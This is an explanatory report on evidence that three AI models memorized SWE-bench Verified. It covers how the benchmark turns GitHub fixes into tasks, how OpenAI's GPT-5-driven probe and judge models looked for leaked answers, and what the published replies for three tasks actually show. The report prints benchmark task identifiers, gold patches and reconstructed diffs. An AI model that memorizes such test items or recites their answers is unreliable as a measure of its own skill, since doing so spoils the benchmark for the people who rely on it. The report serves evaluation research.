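# Evidence that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash memorized SWE-bench Verified

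## How SWE-bench Verified turns public bug fixes into a test

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that AI companies use to measure how well their language models repair real software. Each task comes from a change that programmers made to a public Python project on the code-hosting website GitHub. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview could reproduce details of some tasks and their human-written solutions from memory. OpenAI stopped publishing scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type from Scale AI.

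### One task from start to finish

The task `django__django-11099` began as a bug report about Django, a popular framework for building websites in Python. Django checks that a new username contains only permitted characters by comparing it with a regular expression, a pattern that the text has to match. The pattern ended in a dollar sign to mark the end of the name. Grosse pointed out in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* that in Python the dollar sign also matches just before a final line break, so Django accepted usernames that ended in one. Grosse suggested using `\A` to mark the start of the pattern and `\Z` to mark the end instead. A report of a bug or a missing feature is called an issue. Most projects collect issues on GitHub, but Django has its own tracker.

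A developer then prepared a pull request, which is a proposed code change that a project's maintainers review and merge. Pull requests usually include new tests. During the review, the developer confirmed that the old start marker, `^`, already rejected a leading line break, and put it back. The merged fix therefore differs slightly from Grosse's suggestion. It keeps `^` and changes only `$` to `\Z`, on one line in each of two username checks.

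In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built a program that turns such histories into test items. It records the project's code as it was just before the pull request and takes the pull request's diff, which lists the lines removed and added and their location in each file. Changes to test files supply the hidden tests, which the model does not see, and all other changes become the gold patch, the reference solution. The task description consists of the issue's title and text, plus any comments posted before work on the pull request began. Jimenez and colleagues left out later comments because those might reveal the solution.

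The identifier combines the name of the repository (the project's store of code) with the pull request number. `django__django-11099` means pull request 11099 in the repository `django/django`, with two underscores replacing the slash. The identifier does not include the number of Grosse's report, 30257.

A model under test receives the description and the old code, which it must edit to fix the problem. In 2023 Jimenez and colleagues used a search program to select files for the model and asked for a patch in a single answer. Models now usually work as agents that open files, run commands and make edits over many turns. They do this through a scaffold, the software that connects the model to a computer. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which describes how the research group runs the benchmark, Epoch cuts off network access and deletes all version history after the date of the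 issue. Otherwise a model could look up the human fix.

A task counts as solved only if the model's code passes every test in two hidden groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the gold patch is applied; about 60% of the tasks in the original SWE-bench have just one. Regression tests pass both before and after the fix, and catch edits that break something else. The benchmark score, called the resolution rate, is the share of tasks that a model solves. The grader never compares the model's code with the gold patch. In the username task, Grosse's version of the pattern and the merged version behave the same way, so either should pass.

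### From SWE-bench to SWE-bench Verified

To build the original SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 Python repositories. They kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that touched test files. They then ran the tests with and without each fix, and discarded any task that would not install or that had no test that failed without the fix and passed with it. That left 2,294 tasks. The average task involved a codebase of 438,000 lines and a gold patch that edited 33 of them. The best model in the first round, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

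Some of those failures came from flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes hidden tests that required an exact warning message not mentioned in the issue, and issues too vague to act on. OpenAI and the benchmark's original authors recruited 93 software developers to review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers for each. One reviewer's serious objection was enough to remove a task, and the review eliminated 68.3% of them. OpenAI kept as many of the remaining long tasks as it could, then added others at random to reach 500. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, resolved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the old one.

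The reviewers looked for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. They did not screen for whether a model might already have seen the fix, although OpenAI warned in the same announcement that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks. Jimenez and colleagues designed their method so that anyone could add tasks newer than a model's training data, but Verified is a fixed list. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) found that nearly half of its tasks come from Django alone and that half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

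### The scores in early 2026

By then, developers routinely reported the resolution rate on SWE-bench Verified when they announced new models. OpenAI also used it in its Preparedness Framework, its procedure for tracking risky capabilities. But progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, a gain of 30 tasks out of 500. OpenAI began to ask whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or by the tasks. Many of those tasks turned out to have faulty tests.

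The three models that OpenAI probed stood close together near the top:

- Claude Opus 4.5 had 80.9% in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025). That figure is for the model without extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons at length before answering. With extended thinking it had 80.6%. Both are averages over five runs.
- GPT-5.2 had 80.0% in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025). The score belongs to the Thinking variant. OpenAI probed the separate chat variant for memory, and the announcement gives no SWE-bench Verified score for it.
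- Gemini 3 Flash had 78%, as reported by Kilpatrick (2025), in *Build with Gemini 3 Flash, frontier intelligence that scales with you*.

The highest and lowest of these scores differ by 2.9 percentage points, or about 15 tasks, so help from memory on a few dozen tasks could greatly affect the ranking. The scaffold and the choice of tasks could matter as much. Brand and Denain report that an earlier Claude model, Claude 3.7, went from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold. Companies also have not always run the same tasks. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested its earlier GPT-5 on 477 of the 500.

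### How a fix gets into training data

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, and every fix in the benchmark was on the web before October 2023, when Jimenez and colleagues released the original dataset. Anthropic's public web data for Claude Opus 4.5 runs to May 2025, more than a year and a half later. A given fix could have entered a model's training data in several ways during that time.

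The most ordinary source is the project's own later code. Once maintainers merge a fix, later versions of the file normally contain it. Django publishes the current username checks in its online documentation, with `\Z` in both patterns, and the Linux distribution Debian hosts another copy and lists five duplicates. Training on these files exposes a model to the repaired line, but the files don't show which line changed or what it replaced. They also contain edits made after the fix. For example, the error message beside the first pattern referred to "English letters" at the time of the fix but now refers to unaccented letters from a to z. The wording a model reproduces can therefore give some idea of how old its source was.

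The pages for commits (saved changes in a project's history) and pull requests show the old line next to the new one, along with the new tests and often the reviewers' comments. A developer can get this material without crawling GitHub. Brand and Denain point to public datasets that contain issues and pull requests, including The Stack and SWE-Fixer.

Release notes are less detailed, but they often name new features and the version that introduced them. The hidden tests of another Django task, `django__django-14725`, require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. Django added that parameter in version 4.1, and the release notes cover it.

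Each record in the dataset contains a task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests together. Anyone can download the dataset, and other sites host versions of it. Harbor Hub's *swe-bench* page, for example, offers all 500 tasks and lists them by identifier.

Finally, people discuss the benchmark in papers, blog posts and forums, and sometimes publish the answers. OpenAI's article reporting the problem shows the gold patches of three tasks, including `django__django-11099`, next to their identifiers, so web text collected since February 2026 may contain another copy of those answers.

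### Contamination, memorization and what a model may remember

A benchmark is contaminated when its tasks or solutions are in a model's training data. A model has memorized particular training text when it can reproduce that text and could not have worked it out from the prompt. A model can train on a fix without being able to recite it, so contamination does not imply memorization. OpenAI argues that exposure helps even then, just as students who see the questions and answers before an exam will do better than students who don't, even if they don't learn the answers by heart.

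A correct answer is weak evidence of memory, because a capable model may have reasoned its way there. Occasionally, though, a model's written reasoning clearly doesn't lead to its correct answer. In an example published by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 made errors on a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and ended up having to add 27,903 and 32,768. It wrote 237, which is far from the sum but is the correct answer to the problem. Anthropic found that rephrased AIME questions and official solutions had stayed in the training data despite its filters. Evidence this clear is rare in coding tasks. In the username task, a model that changes `$` to `\Z` may have remembered the patch, or it may have read Grosse's report, which names `\Z`.

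What a model remembers also matters, because memory can raise its score only if it supplies information that the task does not. Three kinds of knowledge differ greatly in this respect.

Knowledge of *the repository's code* means familiarity with the project before the fix, such as where Django keeps its username checks, how its parts fit together, and what style its programmers follow. Brand and Denain think models probably have this knowledge, and that the tasks may be easier for them than equally complex work on private code. This is a reason to be cautious about applying the score to other software. Within the benchmark, though, the model can read the whole codebase, so remembering the code may save it some searching but doesn't give it any facts it couldn't find by reading.

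Knowledge of *the particular fix* means knowing what the pull request changed, including any names, messages or extra behavior that came with it. The solver is not given this, so here memory can turn a failure into a pass. How much it helps depends on the issue. Grosse's report nearly states the solution, so a model that remembers the patch gains little over one that reads carefully. Such hints are common enough that Aleithan and colleagues, in an earlier analysis, called them "solution leak". Brand and Denain disagree with that label, since real bug reports often suggest a fix. Every model gets the hint in its prompt, so it makes the task easier without favoring a model that has seen the answer. Memory of the fix helps most when a task has a narrow test, one that demands an implementation detail the description does not state, such as an arbitrary function name that a model cannot reliably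 deduce.

Knowledge of *the benchmark item* means that the model connects an identifier with the task's text and answer, so it can recall the username bug from the string `django__django-11099` alone. This connection is of little direct use during a test. Epoch AI's prompt, for example, omits the identifier and contains only the issue description and information about the repository, the available tools and the token budget (a limit on how much text the model may process). The connection is more useful as evidence about the training data. A model that can make it has probably trained on a copy of the benchmark or a discussion of it, and a full copy would have included the gold patch and the hidden tests too. But the identifier is built from public facts, so a model that had learned the GitHub page for Django's pull request 11099 could, at least in principle, work out what the string refers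 to without having seen the benchmark.

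## How OpenAI probed the three models for leaked answers

OpenAI began looking for memorized answers after GPT-5.2 passed tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. In Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, a podcast interview released on the day of the announcement, Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said that this discovery led to a wider investigation of models from OpenAI and its competitors. OpenAI largely automated the process, using one language model to question the models under investigation and others to grade the answers.

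### The questioner, the targets and the judges

OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each of the 500 tasks. GPT-5 had the task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests, but the three models received only the prompts GPT-5 wrote. Unlike a model taking the test, they could not read the project's code, so anything they got right about it had to come from the prompt, memory or a good guess.

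GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out details of a task. It could change the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model), the user prompt (the question itself) and its general strategy. It could also write a prefill, the opening words of the target's answer, which the target then continued. In two of the three conversations OpenAI printed, the prefill is a promise to be precise. Having to continue from such a promise probably makes a model less likely to decline or paraphrase. GPT-5 could also respond to earlier replies by dropping an approach that failed or pressing further where a target seemed to have memorized something.

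After each turn, a judge model labeled how much new task-specific information had appeared and rated the response for contamination on a scale from "none" to "strong". This judge was needed because a correct detail is weak evidence of contamination if the prompt already contained it. When a response was rated "strong", another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much to the model being tested.

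Finally, people at OpenAI reviewed the strong examples that appear in its article. OpenAI does not say whether anyone reviewed the other strong examples.

### Why the questioner has the answer

GPT-5 had the gold patch, so it could check each of the target's replies against the real fix and ask about the parts that were still missing. It could also ask for details that are hard to guess. In one of the printed conversations, it asked for the exact wording of a programmer's comment. That wording is better evidence of memorization than the name of the file, which a model can often infer from the subject of the bug report.

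An earlier experiment suggests that this kind of search finds more than a simple test does. In *Alpaca against Vicuna*, Kassem, Mahmoud and colleagues (2024) turned passages from a model's training data into prompts and had an attacker model write 24 variations of each. They kept the variation that scored best and repeated the process three times. The replies overlapped with the training data 23.7% more than with the standard method, which gives the model the beginning of the passage and lets it continue.

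The danger is that the questioner may reveal the answer. Language models readily repeat what is in their prompts, so Kassem and colleagues used a score that penalizes prompts for resembling the text they are meant to elicit:

score = α × overlap(reply, passage) − (1 − α) × overlap(prompt, passage)

Overlap here depends on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, and α sets the balance between the two terms. A prompt that quotes the passage would produce a matching reply but lose points for the quotation. On code and other text from GitHub, the search raised the overlap in one chat model's replies from 0.274 to 0.359, and the prompts it found overlapped slightly less with the original text than the standard prompts did.

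OpenAI left this problem to the judge that checked for leaks. A judge model can detect a paraphrase that a word count would miss. But OpenAI only required that GPT-5 not leak "too much", which allows some hints, and OpenAI does not say where the limit was.

Some leading questions would be hard for either method to catch. For example, if GPT-5 had asked what replaced the dollar sign in the username task's fix, the question would not have contained the new `\Z`, but a good Python programmer could have answered it without seeing the patch. Clues can also build up over several turns. OpenAI does not say whether a target had the earlier turns in its context when it answered a later one. If it did, a single prompt and reply would not show all the clues the target had.

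The judgments in the leak check may also have been less independent than they appear. In *Cross-Context Verification*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 review three samples, then had the same model check the findings with access to the reviewer's reasoning. It confirmed all 15 findings, including some that Song considered arguable. The experiment was tiny and tested a different kind of judgment, but a judge that knew a response already had a strong rating might have agreed just as readily. OpenAI does not say what its judges could see or which models it used as judges.

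### How the probe differs from the usual test for memorization

Researchers usually test for memorization by giving a model the start of a passage and checking whether it continues word for word. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) split a string from the training data into a prefix and a continuation. They call the continuation extractable if the model reproduces it exactly when given the prefix and choosing the most likely next token (a word or part of a word) at every step. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789", a model passes if it completes "My phone number is" with that number. Their experiments required an exact match of 50 tokens, or about 25 words. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) still describes the prefix test as the common way to measure memorization.

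To run it on SWE-bench Verified, a tester could show a model the first part of a gold patch and compare the next lines with the original. OpenAI's probe is much looser:

| | Carlini and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The exact text that comes before the passage | Anything GPT-5 chooses to write |
| Attempts per item | One | Up to 15 |
| What counts as a find | The same 50 tokens | New task-specific details, as rated by a judge model |
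| Comparison with unseen material | A model trained on other data | None published |

A looser test than prefix completion makes sense for these models. Writing a good prefix requires knowing the form in which the model saw the text, and outsiders do not know whether Claude or Gemini trained on a commit page, a dataset record or neither. A short prefix can also miss much of what a model memorized. The largest model that Carlini and colleagues tested completed 33% of the sequences when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. Developers also train chat models to answer prompts, not to continue them. Kassem and colleagues warn that prefix tests can therefore give a false sense of privacy.

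*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of memorization. Text is "discoverable" if a model reproduces it when given the true prefix, and "extractable" if someone without access to the training data can construct a prompt that makes the model reproduce it. Carlini and colleagues' test therefore measures discoverable memorization. OpenAI's probe fits neither definition, because GPT-5 could write any prompt but already had the text it was trying to elicit. Both definitions also require a verbatim copy, which a strong rating in OpenAI's probe apparently did not, since one of the printed examples contains a diff that the target model itself labeled approximate.

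### Why the missing control matters

A questioner that can try any prompt may find one that makes a model produce the right text even if the model never saw that text. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, using a method that searches for a short prompt to elicit a chosen sentence. The method got the language model Llama 2 13B to produce a famous remark by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. It also worked on a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training cutoff. The model may well have memorized Gretzky's remark, but the method's success is not evidence that it did.

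Even the stricter prefix test gives false positives when the text is short. Cooper and colleagues ran it on OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 newer ones. With continuations of 10 tokens, the model completed 7.54% of the passages it had trained on, and the false-positive rate, measured on the newer passages, was 1.84%. About a quarter of the apparent memorization could therefore have been ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, so matches were rarer but much stronger evidence of memorization. A fix as small as the one in the username task is easier to predict than a long patch.

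OpenAI's severity judge looked for new information in the target model's answers, and its leak judge checked whether GPT-5's prompts had given that information away. As described, neither judge tested whether the target had guessed a correct detail, which a model could do if it was good at predicting how programmers fix such bugs.

OpenAI could have measured this with a control run. It would take fixes that Django and the other projects merged after the targets' training cutoffs, turn them into tasks in the same way, and give GPT-5 the same 15 turns on each. The targets could not have memorized these fixes, so every strong rating would be a false alarm. Cooper and colleagues show how to use such controls to judge a single case. With N control items, they compute

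p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

A small p means an unseen item would rarely look as suspicious as the one being tested. Suppose OpenAI had run 99 new tasks and five had received strong ratings. A strong rating on a benchmark task would then have a p of 6/100, which is above the common 5% threshold. If none of the 99 had received a strong rating, p would be 1/100. The new tasks would also have to be free of code the model trained on, because a new pull request can contain old code.

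OpenAI did not publish a run of the probe on tasks the models could not have seen. It did run the same probe on SWE-bench Pro and found much weaker signs of contamination, so GPT-5 evidently does not rate contamination as strong on every benchmark it probes. However, the SWE-bench Pro tasks cover more repositories and several programming languages, and OpenAI does not say that they are newer than the models' training data. They are therefore too different to show how often the probe would falsely report contamination on an unseen Django task.

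### What the search can establish

The probe paired 500 tasks with three target models, for 1,500 combinations. With up to 15 turns each, it could have produced as many as 22,500 exchanges. OpenAI published one conversation per model, each on a different task.

If a model recites text that it could neither infer nor read in the prompt, even one example is enough to show that it remembers something about that task. OpenAI's main claim about the probe is also about individual tasks. OpenAI says that all the models it tested could reproduce the gold patch or exact details of the description "for certain tasks".

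OpenAI published three cases chosen for their strength, so they don't show how common this kind of memorization is. In the Latent Space interview, Olivia Watkins, a researcher on OpenAI's evaluation team, said that the "contamination auditor agent" had found "many instances" across the models. She described the evidence as showing "at minimum familiarity", but gave no numbers. The podcast's written introduction makes the stronger claim that the models needed only a task's identifier. That is true of the published prompt for Gemini, but the prompts for GPT-5.2 and Claude also contained information about the task.

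Even a full count could be too high, because some strong ratings might be false alarms, or too low, because the probe might miss memorized material that none of GPT-5's prompts brought out. Cooper and colleagues stress that a model's failure to reproduce a text under one procedure is not evidence that it hasn't memorized the text.

### What OpenAI did not publish

OpenAI's article does not give the number of strong or weaker cases for any model, or an error rate for either judge. Even if the severity judge wrongly rated only 1% of responses as strong, 22,500 responses would include 225 false strong ratings. If those errors fell at random, about 14% of the 1,500 combinations would have at least one, since 1 − 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.14. The leak judge would remove only the cases in which GPT-5 had given too much away.

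OpenAI later published this kind of information in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, its July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, which compares the conclusions of AI agents with those of software engineers. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed an opinion before seeing the automated analysis. Their judgments overlapped with the agents' categories in 74% of cases. That audit concerned faulty tasks, so the figure is weak evidence of how well a judge model can recognize memorization, and the article adds no contamination counts for SWE-bench Verified.

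The best available leakage rates come from a different group and different models. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, gave models a task's identifier and a small part of its description, then revealed more of the description round by round. Human experts compared each reply with the reference information and looked for correct details not yet in the prompt. They found clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of tasks for every model evaluated. On more than 18%, the model recalled part of the patch, the modified lines or information specific to the tests.

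The 18% figure is more informative than the 65%, which apparently includes replies that only named the right file or function. A model that knows Django well can often work those out from the bug report. The experts also avoided some of the risk that comes with free-form hints, because they revealed only the description. But Chen and colleagues don't describe running this recall test on tasks the models could not have seen, so it is unclear how much of the 18% is prediction rather than recall. The models they tested, which include GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, are also not the ones OpenAI probed.

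As of November 2026, outsiders still could not check OpenAI's ratings task by task. Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI published its finding without the per-task labels. Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail that includes leakage checks and a separate score for any cleaner subset of tasks.

Independent checks are especially valuable because OpenAI competes with the other companies whose models it probed. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points to a possible strategic motive, since contamination can make rivals' models look better than they are. There is some evidence against this motive, because OpenAI also reported contamination in its own model, and Latent Space observed that OpenAI was recommending a replacement benchmark on which its models were behind.

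### Why the results do not rank the models

OpenAI says it chose the three targets to exclude reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It does not explain why, but one likely reason is that a reasoning model could work out a fix during the conversation, which would look like recall. OpenAI also acknowledges that there is probably a "non-trivial capability gap" between the three.

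That gap could affect the results, because a more capable model may remember more and may also be better at guessing a fix it has never seen. In the model family that Carlini and colleagues studied, a tenfold increase in size raised the share of memorized sequences in their test set by 19 percentage points. GPT-5 also used a prefill in the printed conversations with Claude and Gemini but not in the one with GPT-5.2, and it asked for different details in each. So one target reciting more than another does not show that it was trained on more of the benchmark.

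## What GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced

Each conversation that OpenAI selected from GPT-5's search consists of one prompt and one reply. OpenAI presents it with the gold patch and a few lines of comment, but does not compare the reply with the patch line by line or distinguish memory of a project's code from memory of a fix or of the benchmark item. The replies differ considerably in how closely they match the patches and in what kind of memory they suggest. Gemini returned a complete fix, GPT-5.2 put the right lines in the wrong place, and Claude quoted code that the fix deleted.

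### GPT-5.2 and Django's login check

The `authenticate()` method of Django's `ModelBackend` class checks a username and password against a website's database. Augustin (2019) pointed out in *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None* that the method queried the database even when it had no username to look for. This can happen on a site that supports a second way of logging in, because `ModelBackend` may receive login details intended for the other system. Both the query and the slow password calculation that follows it are then unnecessary. Augustin suggested two lines that end the method early if the username or password is missing. The gold patch for `django__django-11451` adds exactly those two lines.

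GPT-5 presented its question as a "memory game". It gave GPT-5.2 the identifier and nine of the ten words in the issue's title, leaving out only `ModelBackend.authenticate()`. It asked for the full sentence and the code change, and offered bonus points for the exact diff. Because GPT-5 asked for a "best guess", GPT-5.2's reply may mix recall with guesswork.

GPT-5.2 supplied the missing name and the correct file, `django/contrib/auth/backends.py`. It also wrote the new condition exactly as it appears in the gold patch, including the check for a missing password, which the prompt did not mention. But it put the condition in a different place. In the gold patch, the check comes after a step that looks for the username under another name:

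```python
if username is None:
    username = kwargs.get(...)             # look under the custom name
if username is None or password is None:   # new check
    return
```

GPT-5.2 put the check before that step:

```python
if username is None or password is None:   # new check
    return
if username is None:                       # can no longer be true
    username = kwargs.get(...)
```

The order matters on sites that identify users by something other than a username. Suppose a site uses email addresses and calls `authenticate(request, email="ada@example.org", password="...")`. The method has a `username` parameter but no `email` parameter, so `username` starts as `None` and Python puts the address in `kwargs`, which collects any extra named values.

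With the gold patch, the method first gets the address from `kwargs` and stores it as the username. Neither value is then missing, so the method looks up the user. GPT-5.2's version first checks whether `username` is `None`. It is, so the method stops before reading the address, and Ada can't log in this way even with the right password. The next two lines, which were meant to handle this situation, can never take effect.

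GPT-5.2's version breaks logins on such a site only when code passes the username under the site's own name for the field. Users could still log in through Django's built-in form, which passes what they typed under the name `username` even if the field has a different name on the site, as code in an older bug report on Django's tracker shows. The version also fixes the useless query that Augustin reported. But the logins it breaks worked before, and a regression test covering them would fail.

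OpenAI describes GPT-5.2 as producing "the exact gold patch" without mentioning the difference in placement. In the next sentence, it more accurately credits GPT-5.2 with knowing the class, the method and the new condition. But the stronger description has spread, and Song, who later retested all three tasks, lists this one as a reported case of verbatim reproduction.

The rest of GPT-5.2's diff is also approximate. It includes a line, `UserModel = get_user_model()`, that is not in the method shown in the gold patch, and it omits a two-line comment that Augustin's report quotes from the original code. The header, which should give the position and length of the edited passage, places its start at line 1 instead of line 39 and indicates that it grows by one line, although the diff adds two. A program that applies patches would reject the diff.

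This reply is good evidence that GPT-5.2 memorized Django's code, though imperfectly. It reproduced several lines of the method that were not in the prompt, such as the call that looks up a user. The evidence that it memorized the fix is weaker, because the prompt already contained "username is None", and a programmer who guards against a missing username may well think of a missing password too.

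The misplaced check also gives some idea of what GPT-5.2 might have learned. The gold patch shows the correct order, and so does Django's later code, which heindrickdumdum0217 quotes in *Security concerrn in ModelBackend*. But Augustin's report prints the two suggested lines on their own, and a comment in its copy of the old method marks where they belong. A model that remembered the suggestion but not that comment could easily make GPT-5.2's mistake, and so could a model that guessed the condition.

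The reply also does not clearly show that GPT-5.2 recognized the benchmark item. GPT-5 gave it the identifier and most of the title, and a model familiar with Django could infer `ModelBackend` from the title alone. To test whether GPT-5.2 recognized the identifier, GPT-5 would have had to leave out the title.

Memory would also help little on this task, because Augustin's report gives the two new lines and shows where to put them. A solver that followed GPT-5.2's recollection instead of the report would do worse.

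### Claude Opus 4.5 and the deleted Astropy code

Astropy is a Python library for astronomers. Its `Table` class stores data in columns. The class used to convert structured arrays, in which each entry has several named fields, to a type called `NdarrayMixin`. The issue behind `astropy__astropy-13236` was a proposal to end this conversion.

GPT-5 gave Claude the subject of the issue and the identifier. It also included that the conversion depended on an `if` statement with a comment directly above it, and that the pull request had changed the code below the comment. It then prompted Claude for the file, the function, the comment and the changed code, all word for word. It did not give Claude any of the code.

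Claude correctly named the file `astropy/table/table.py` and the method `_convert_data_to_col`. It quoted the comment "Structured ndarray gets viewed as a mixin unless already a valid mixin class" and the four lines of code under it. Every word and symbol matches the original, as does the line break after "valid" in the comment. A model could guess the file from the subject of the issue, but would be very unlikely to guess all this wording.

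Claude had clearly memorized the passage, but the passage is the code from before the patch. The gold patch deletes seven lines (the two-line comment, the four lines of code and a blank line) and adds nothing. OpenAI writes that Claude recalled the "exact 4-line functional change the PR introduced", but the pull request removed those lines.

The same lines were therefore available in sources unrelated to the fix. They are lines 1245 to 1250 of an Astropy 5.0 file that predates the fix, in a code collection hosted by DragonFly BSD. They are also in the GitHub issue, which Lightrun's *Consider removing auto-transform of structured column into NdarrayMixin* copies. The source code in Astropy's current documentation no longer contains them, so Claude must have learned them from an older version of the file or from a text that quotes the old code, such as the issue, the diff or the benchmark's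 record of the task.

Claude's reply does not help much in deciding between these sources. One way to see this is to compare two probabilities:

strength of the evidence = P(reply | model remembers the fix) / P(reply | model remembers only the old code)

A large ratio would make the reply strong evidence that the model remembers the fix, while a ratio close to 1 would mean that the reply fits both explanations about equally well. Here the ratio is close to 1, because a model that learned Astropy 5.0 thoroughly but never saw the pull request could also quote the comment and the four lines once GPT-5's prompt directed it to the code that converts structured arrays. The reply is still very strong evidence that Claude remembers the repository, because a model that knew neither the old file nor a text quoting it would almost never produce this wording.

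A question about what happened to the old code would have been a better test. The issue proposed first adding a warning that the behavior would change, then removing the conversion in version 5.2. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which studies what information coding agents need from a task, lists both proposals and notes that the gold patch removes the code. It also records that the hidden tests compare tables with and without the conversion.

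A solver that took only the first step would leave the conversion in place and probably fail, so it could help to remember that the developers had removed the code at once. But Claude's answer was that the pull request "removed/changed" the code to stop the conversion, which covers both possibilities and repeats information GPT-5 had already provided. None of GPT-5's questions covered whether the pull request had added a warning.

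The text that Claude did recall would not give a solver any new information, because an agent taking the test finds the same lines in both the file and the task description. *SWE-Touch* (2026), a benchmark in which a simulated user edits the code while an agent is working, prints this part of the repository for the same task, including the comment and conditional.

Claude's reply also does not show that it recognizes the benchmark item. As with GPT-5.2, the prompt contained the identifier and a description of the issue, so Claude could have answered from the description alone.

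### Gemini 3 Flash and the username patterns

GPT-5's prompt for Gemini contained much less detail. It requested the task text of `django__django-11099`, "character-for-character", and then the complete gold patch with file paths and line numbers, but did not mention usernames, patterns or line breaks. It gave Gemini only the identifier, the name of the benchmark and the general layout of the text.

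Gemini answered with the correct bug. Its diff edits the right file, `django/contrib/auth/validators.py`, and replaces `^[\w.@+-]+$` with `^[\w.@+-]+\Z` in both username checks, as the gold patch does. The line numbers are also correct. Gemini gave the header `@@ -7,7 +7,7 @@` for the first passage, which means the passage begins at line 7 and is seven lines long both before and after the change. For the second passage, it gave the correct starting line, 17.

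Gemini's diff differs from the gold patch in two small ways. Gemini left out the blank line at the start of each passage, so each passage is a line shorter than its header indicates, and a patch program would reject the diff as malformed. It also put an import statement after the first header, where the gold patch has no text. Neither difference affects the fix. Gemini's is the only one of the three replies that contains the whole change in the right place.

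Gemini reproduced the task text much less accurately. The original title is "UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames", and Gemini wrote "UsernameValidator allows trailing newlines." The first sentence of its description closely follows Grosse's report, naming both checks and quoting the old pattern. It then gives a two-sentence summary that leaves out most of Grosse's explanation, including the remark that few people know how the dollar sign behaves in Python.

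Grosse's report proposed a pattern with `\A`, but Gemini's version of the report suggests the one with `^` that Django eventually merged. Gemini apparently attributed part of the finished fix to the issue, perhaps because it remembered the fix better than the description. A model could also arrive at this pattern by changing only the faulty symbol, so the `^` alone doesn't show that Gemini remembered the fix.

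Gemini's diff has the old error message about "English letters" and puts the patterns in single quotes, whereas Django's current file uses double quotes. Gemini's text therefore did not come from the current file alone. It could have come from the original diff, a benchmark record or an older release that already included the fix.

Nothing about the number 11099 suggests usernames, so a model could know every line of Django, before and after the fix, and still be unable to connect the number with the fix. Gemini must have learned the connection from a text that contains both, unless it made a lucky guess or an earlier turn had revealed the subject.

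Several kinds of text contain both, including the pull request's GitHub page and the benchmark's record. A page on Django's bug tracker can also connect them, since developers often post a link to the pull request there. Django's commit messages are a less likely source. The message for the login fix discussed above, for example, gives Augustin's ticket number, 30556, but not the pull request number, 11451. If the username fix followed the same practice, a copy of the code with all its commit messages would not have been enough.

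Gemini also remembered part of Grosse's description, so the benchmark's record, which combines all of this, is a plausible source. But the tracker page has Grosse's full report and a link to the pull request, so Gemini could have learned the connection without training on SWE-bench Verified. Its reply is still better evidence of memory of the fix than GPT-5.2's or Claude's, and it is the only one that suggests any memory of the benchmark item.

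Memorization barely helps a solver on this task either, because Grosse named the module to edit, supplied a working pattern and called the required change "trivial".

### The chance of matching by accident

The probability that a model exactly matches a text it has never seen is the product of the probabilities of choosing each correct token, given the tokens before it. If the average probability per token is *p* (strictly, the geometric mean) and the text has *n* tokens, then

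P(exact match) = pⁿ

GPT-5.2's new condition and the `return` after it come to about 10 tokens. The comment and code that Claude quoted come to roughly 70. No one has published values of *p* for these passages, but a few assumed values show how much the length matters:

| Assumed average chance per token | 10 tokens | 70 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 10²¹ |
| 80% | 1 in 9 | 1 in 6 million |
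| 90% | 1 in 3 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 95% | 1 in 1.7 | 1 in 36 |

If a model had an 80% chance of matching each token, it would match the short fix by accident about once in nine attempts and the longer passage almost never. But raising the assumed chance to 95% would make an accidental match of the longer passage more than 100,000 times as likely.

The likelihood of an accidental match also depends on the number of attempts, and GPT-5 could question each model up to 7,500 times (500 tasks with 15 turns each). If every reply had a 1 in 1,600 chance of matching a passage by accident, 7,500 replies would produce about five accidental matches on average. If the chance were 1 in 6 million, the probability of getting even one would be about 1 in 800.

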